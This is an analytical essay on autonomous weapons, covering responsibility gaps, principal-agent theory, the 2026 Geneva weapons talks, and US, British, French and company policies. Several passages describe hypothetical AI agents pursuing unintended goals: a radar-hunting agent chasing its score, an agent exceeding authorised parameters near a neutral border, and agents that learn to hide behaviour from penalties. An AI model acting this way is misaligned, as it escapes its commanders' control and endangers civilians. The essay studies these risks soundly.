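In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that a learning system would behave unpredictably. The commander sent the weapon but didn't choose its victims and couldn't have predicted its choice. The machine made the choice, but it can't suffer, so punishing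 it would be meaningless.

Sparrow held that people can fight a just war only if someone is responsible for the deaths they cause, and he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act with enough independence that their commanders cannot fully control them but are too young to bear full responsibility.

One reply is that several people can share the blame. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders and developers are responsible for the conditions in which a weapon acts, even if they do not choose each target. Similarly, an owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though the owner did not choose the victim. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which regulators decide how much risk is tolerable. If a weapon fails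 more often than the standard allows, someone has usually broken the rules. If it meets a fair standard, using it may not be wrong even if nobody is at fault for a death it causes.

These replies work well for a weapon with a known failure rate, but less well for one that pursues an unintended goal. Such a weapon may fail more often as it finds new ways to reach that goal, which would make the earlier rate misleading. But the incidents of 2026 also weaken Sparrow's argument, because developers and commanders now know that capable agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. A commander who released such an agent with live weapons could not plausibly claim that an unauthorised attack was unforeseeable, even if she couldn't have predicted the particular victims.

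### Soldiers, mutineers and mercenaries

Armies have always been made up of agents with their own ends. In 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused orders. Many would defend their trenches but not attack. General Philippe Pétain punished some of them, but also improved their food, gave them more leave and paused the large offensives. In June 2023, fighters of the Russian mercenary company Wagner took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. They turned back within about a day, after their leader made a deal with the government.

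The American political scientist Peter Feaver built a theory of civil-military relations on this problem. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he treated the government as a principal that wants work done, and the armed forces as an agent that does the work but may have other preferences. The agent can "work" as the government wants or "shirk" by doing what it prefers. Its choice depends on how far their preferences differ, how likely the government is to notice shirking and how severely it would punish it. If officers would gain 10 by shirking and lose 50 if the government caught them, they work only when the chance of getting caught is above 20 percent.

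Payne applies the same idea to AI and thinks its speed and unfamiliar way of thinking make the problem harder. People can also distort what a machine does. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system meant to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. Scharre told Rodriguez that KGB officers got credit for sending in reports, so they sent in worthless ones. The officers were pursuing their careers, much as the agent in the valley pursued its score.

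So fighters with their own ends are not new. Machines would differ from soldiers mainly in what those ends might be and how people could influence them. Pétain knew that his soldiers wanted to live, rest and see their families. A commander might not know what her planning agent wanted until it acted, and an offer of leave would not motivate it. Threats of punishment might also do little, since penalties in training may only teach an agent to hide what it does.

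Soldiers' own ends also tend to limit wars, because soldiers get tired and frightened and want to go home. Mercenaries can have the opposite incentive, since peace may put them out of work. The radar-hunting agent would resemble the mercenaries, because a ceasefire would end its supply of targets. It would have even less reason to stop than they do, since it could not retire or spend money.

Drones that run the same software could also all disobey at once. If each of 100 soldiers has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing an order, about five will refuse and the rest can carry on. If 100 drones run the same software and there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them ignore the order, usually all of them will obey, but one time in 20 none will. The average number that disobey is the same in both cases, but the drones are much more likely to leave a government with no force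 to use against the ones that disobey.

Copies also have advantages over human soldiers. Developers can run the same agent through thousands of simulated ceasefires, read its records and correct every copy with one update, if the agents accept it. An army could also use software from several developers, so that a single flaw would not affect all its weapons. This would cost more and make the weapons harder to coordinate. The systems would also need different training, since similar training could give them the same flaw.

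## The Geneva decision of 2026 and the rules on human control

A government that doubts whether its rival's weapons would obey a ceasefire has a reason to want shared rules on how armies build and use them. Countries have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, at the end of their Seventh Review Conference, the treaty's members agreed to work on the rules for two more years but did not decide whether the result would be legally binding.

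### What the conference decided

A group of government experts will develop an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. A News reports that the group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have and may propose a binding protocol to the convention.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to start treaty negotiations at once. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, whose forces have reportedly tested autonomous weapons, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the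 Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. Even if each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be only 28 percent. In practice governments influence one another, and a few military powers led the opposition.

Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, that they could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to control its own. The United States has long preferred voluntary standards to a new treaty. The Associated Press writes that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons.

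Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the decision as a missed opportunity. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wants new law found the result disappointing but thought it could have been much worse, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026).

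The diplomat's verdict seems fair. The experts must now write an instrument, and they have an agreed text to start from. But any member will still be able to block the result in 2028.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Britain's government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and the group asked what that promise meant. Article 36 wanted people to have meaningful control over each attack. In 2016 it listed what such control would require: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone accountable for the outcome.

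The American directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person can exercise judgement without having control. An officer who studies a valley for a week and then launches a drone with no radio has used a great deal of judgement, but she cannot control the drone after launch.

Diplomats in Geneva combined judgement and control in a compromise phrase. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but did not specify when people had to exercise them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates considered whether the phrase would allow a person to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected its target.

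By September 2026 delegates were referring to "control and human judgement", without the qualifier "context-appropriate". "Meaningful" had disappeared from the main drafts much earlier. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Losing the adjectives matters less than losing the details that would define them. According to Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, the adopted text requires enough control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. This states the purpose of human control, but not how many minutes people must spend on a target or whether they must be able to recall a drone.

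### The expert group's text of September 2026

The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening in those tasks. Before the adoption, the chair explained how members had understood the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had rejected proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or main function.

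The definition covers a weapon that decides which targets to attack within a category chosen by people, such as "tanks", but not one that attacks a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a particular tank formation. It therefore includes the Harpy but not a homing missile fired at one ship. Anduril's Altius might also count, even if an operator makes every final decision, because the chair's reading depends on what the drone can do, not on what its owners allow.

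Before using a weapon, armies would have to review whether it is lawful and understand its likely effects in different circumstances. The July draft also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed measures to help users understand how their weapons work, which it considers a key part of meaningful control.

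During use, people would have to exercise the control and judgement needed to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The July draft banned using a weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final text still restricts weapons that cannot comply with that law. It also lists several late cuts, which Human Rights Watch blames on Russia, the United States and others.

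| Subject | Before the late changes | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Mentioned | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Mentioned | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
| Law that the text covers | All international law | Humanitarian law only |

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant, direct human control. Other members may read the text differently, but they will have to deal with readings like Türkiye's when they write the instrument.

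### A drone that picks targets inside a set area

Suppose an army sends drones to attack military lorries inside a marked area for one hour. People have chosen the area, the time and the kind of target, but the software picks each lorry, so the definition covers the drones. Whether the army may use them depends largely on where they would attack.

Suppose the drone's software attacks 95 percent of the military lorries it sees and mistakes 2 percent of civilian lorries for military ones. In a valley with 40 military and 10 civilian lorries, it would attack 38 military lorries and, on average, 0.2 civilian ones. On a road with 5 military and 500 civilian lorries, it would attack about 5 military lorries and 10 civilian ones. About two thirds of its attacks on the road would hit civilian lorries, even though its error rate is the same in both places.

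The commander therefore needs to know the error rate and the traffic. She also needs a way to limit the attack if a refugee convoy turns into the valley. If the drone has no radio, she can rely only on the limits she set before launch. Those limits could be enough on Türkiye's reading, but Article 36's list includes a chance to intervene in time.

The ICRC wanted firmer limits. It proposed that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These remain military objects, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon. This rule would have prohibited the reported attack in Zaporizhzhia, since propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. A second ICRC proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would cover the drones near Bakhmut if they were meant to recognise and attack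 soldiers. Both cases are much harder to settle under the adopted text, because the answer depends on what the operators knew and expected.

### A command agent that sets its own subgoals

The text covers weapons that select and engage targets, so it seems to leave out planning agents that only recommend them. In AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli criticises the Geneva agenda as "very narrow" because it omits the growing use of AI to generate targets. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, asks in the same article how anyone could ensure that operators do more than rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations.

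It is less clear whether the rules cover an agent that can also send orders to armed drones. Together, the agent and the drones can identify, select and engage a target, even if neither can do so alone. A government could count them as one system, or it could treat the agent as office software and each drone as a weapon that attacks a target received from headquarters. The second reading would exempt the agent, even though it makes most of the decisions.

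Türkiye's statement also bears on subgoals, because it said that 36(d), one paragraph on human control, does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". That would probably permit the agent in sector 7 to rearrange its surveillance tasks. It is less clear whether a person who authorised "air superiority" also authorised a flight along a neutral country's border. If parameters can be as broad as that order, they limit very little, and they would be much stricter if they had to specify the area, the duration, the kinds of target and the actions that need fresh approval.

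Davidovic would expect even such an agent to leave too little room for human judgement. The text has no measure of how much room is enough, so it doesn't settle her objection.

### Whether the rules reach a goal that drifts

The September text only indirectly covers an AI agent that pursues an unintended goal. A commander who knows that her agent may start pursuing such a goal cannot anticipate what it will do, so using it to carry out attacks could be unlawful. The text treats the agent as an unreliable weapon, like a missile with a faulty seeker, and the reason the agent is unreliable does not affect whether it is lawful.

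This works when the drift leads to attacks on civilians, but not for the radar-hunting agent. Humanitarian law protects civilians, prisoners and wounded soldiers, but it does not prevent a commander's own weapons from undermining her plan. The agent might attack only enemy radars, inside the right valley and at the right hour. Because radars are military by nature, it could satisfy even the ICRC's stricter rule while endangering the transports.

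The agent in sector 7 shows another gap. Rules about attacks would not stop an unarmed surveillance drone from flying near a neutral country, because the flight is not an attack. Other parts of international law protect that country's airspace, but according to Human Rights Watch, the late changes narrowed the text to humanitarian law.

The cuts also removed some of the text that would have been most useful for detecting an unintended goal. Such goals usually come from training, which is part of development. Testers would look for them by checking whether a system behaves predictably when the highest-scoring action differs from the one it was ordered to take, and investigators would need traceable records to find out what went wrong. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* shows that delegates had already complained in January 2026 that the draft lacked agreed language on predictability,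 reliability and traceability. That language was back in the draft by July, and negotiators cut it again in September.

Diplomats must have known about the danger. At the November conference, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel pointed out that AI agents had gone beyond their set parameters in recent tests, and warned against building such unpredictable agents into weapons, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*. But the text allows only for weapons that stay within the limits people set or malfunction, and has no category for a system that looks for a way around those limits.

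An instrument could cover weapons whose AI agents might pursue their own ends without mentioning minds or intentions. It could require tests in which an agent's orders conflict with the score it was trained to maximize, new tests after developers retrain the agent or its memory grows, and a stopping mechanism that the agent cannot alter. States already accept similar requirements for other dangerous machines. They would find it harder to let rivals check the results, and Türkiye has objected to any duty to share source code or training data.

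### American, British and French policy

In the United States, no general rule requires a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, and it requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons. Weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask for further instructions. This comes closer to addressing drift than the Geneva text does, though a system that had learned the wrong goal might not recognise that it should stop. The White House ordered a 90-day review of the directive in the summer of 2026, but AFP was still describing "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard that November.

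Britain has promised since 2022 not to use weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In June 2026 Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This reasoning matches the delegation game, in which each state delegates because it expects its rival to do so. It may be sound for shooting down missiles, but a state should not accept more civilian deaths just because its adversary is indifferent to them.

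France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told AFP that what this control means depends on the system and the operation. The three countries use similar words, and all leave much of the decision to their own armed forces.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

For a time, a company's contract contained one of the clearest limits on American military AI. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits and argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal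 agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Pentagon officials said they did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. They had a point, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a commander needs to know that her software will work in a crisis. Anthropic also had a point, because it knew how its models failed and no law clearly prohibited the use it feared.

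OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today", so the limit should hold even if the Pentagon later relaxed its directive. But the limit forbids only what the present rules already forbid, and those rules do not require a person to approve each attack.

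### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American promise is broader because it also covers the information a president receives. Under the shared statement, a leader could make the final decision alone after software had chosen every report the leader saw. A false warning could then cause harm without anyone violating the statement. If Petrov had seen only a summary that left out the number of missiles, for example, he would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

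Neither statement is a treaty, and no inspector can check what software runs inside another country's command centre. Officers and officials can still cite the statements against a proposal to automate. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep this power, as they did when SAGE automated other parts of American air defence.

### Flexible rules or a ban

Supporters of flexible rules can point to the guns that defend warships against missiles. Gisel notes that these guns pose little risk to civilians at sea. Requiring a person to approve every shot would lead to sailors' deaths and protect few other people. The lorry example also supports flexibility, since the same drone could be fairly safe in an empty valley and disastrous on a busy road. Flexible rules are also more likely to keep the United States and Russia in the talks.

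But a flexible standard lets each army judge its own compliance, often in secret and under pressure to win. If "appropriate" control means whatever a commander can manage in the time available, faster weapons will lower the standard without anyone changing the rule.

The ICRC wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Ships could therefore keep their missile defences. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier may surrender or fall wounded after the launch, and the weapon may not detect this. Police forces or armed groups could also acquire such weapons. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, again called for a ban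 on autonomous weapons that target people.

In 1995 members of the same convention banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. In 1997 a group of governments went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines, without the United States, Russia or China. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want states to consider a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, outside the convention, if the Geneva talks fail.

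The mine ban also shows how such a treaty can weaken. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the mine ban, since a software update could turn a drone that targets tanks into one that targets people.

If an agent acquired a goal nobody intended, flexible rules would help only if someone noticed the change in time. A ban on targeting people would help even if nobody noticed, because an army that complied with it would not have given the agent a weapon built to recognise and attack people. The agent would therefore have fewer ways to kill them, whatever its goal.
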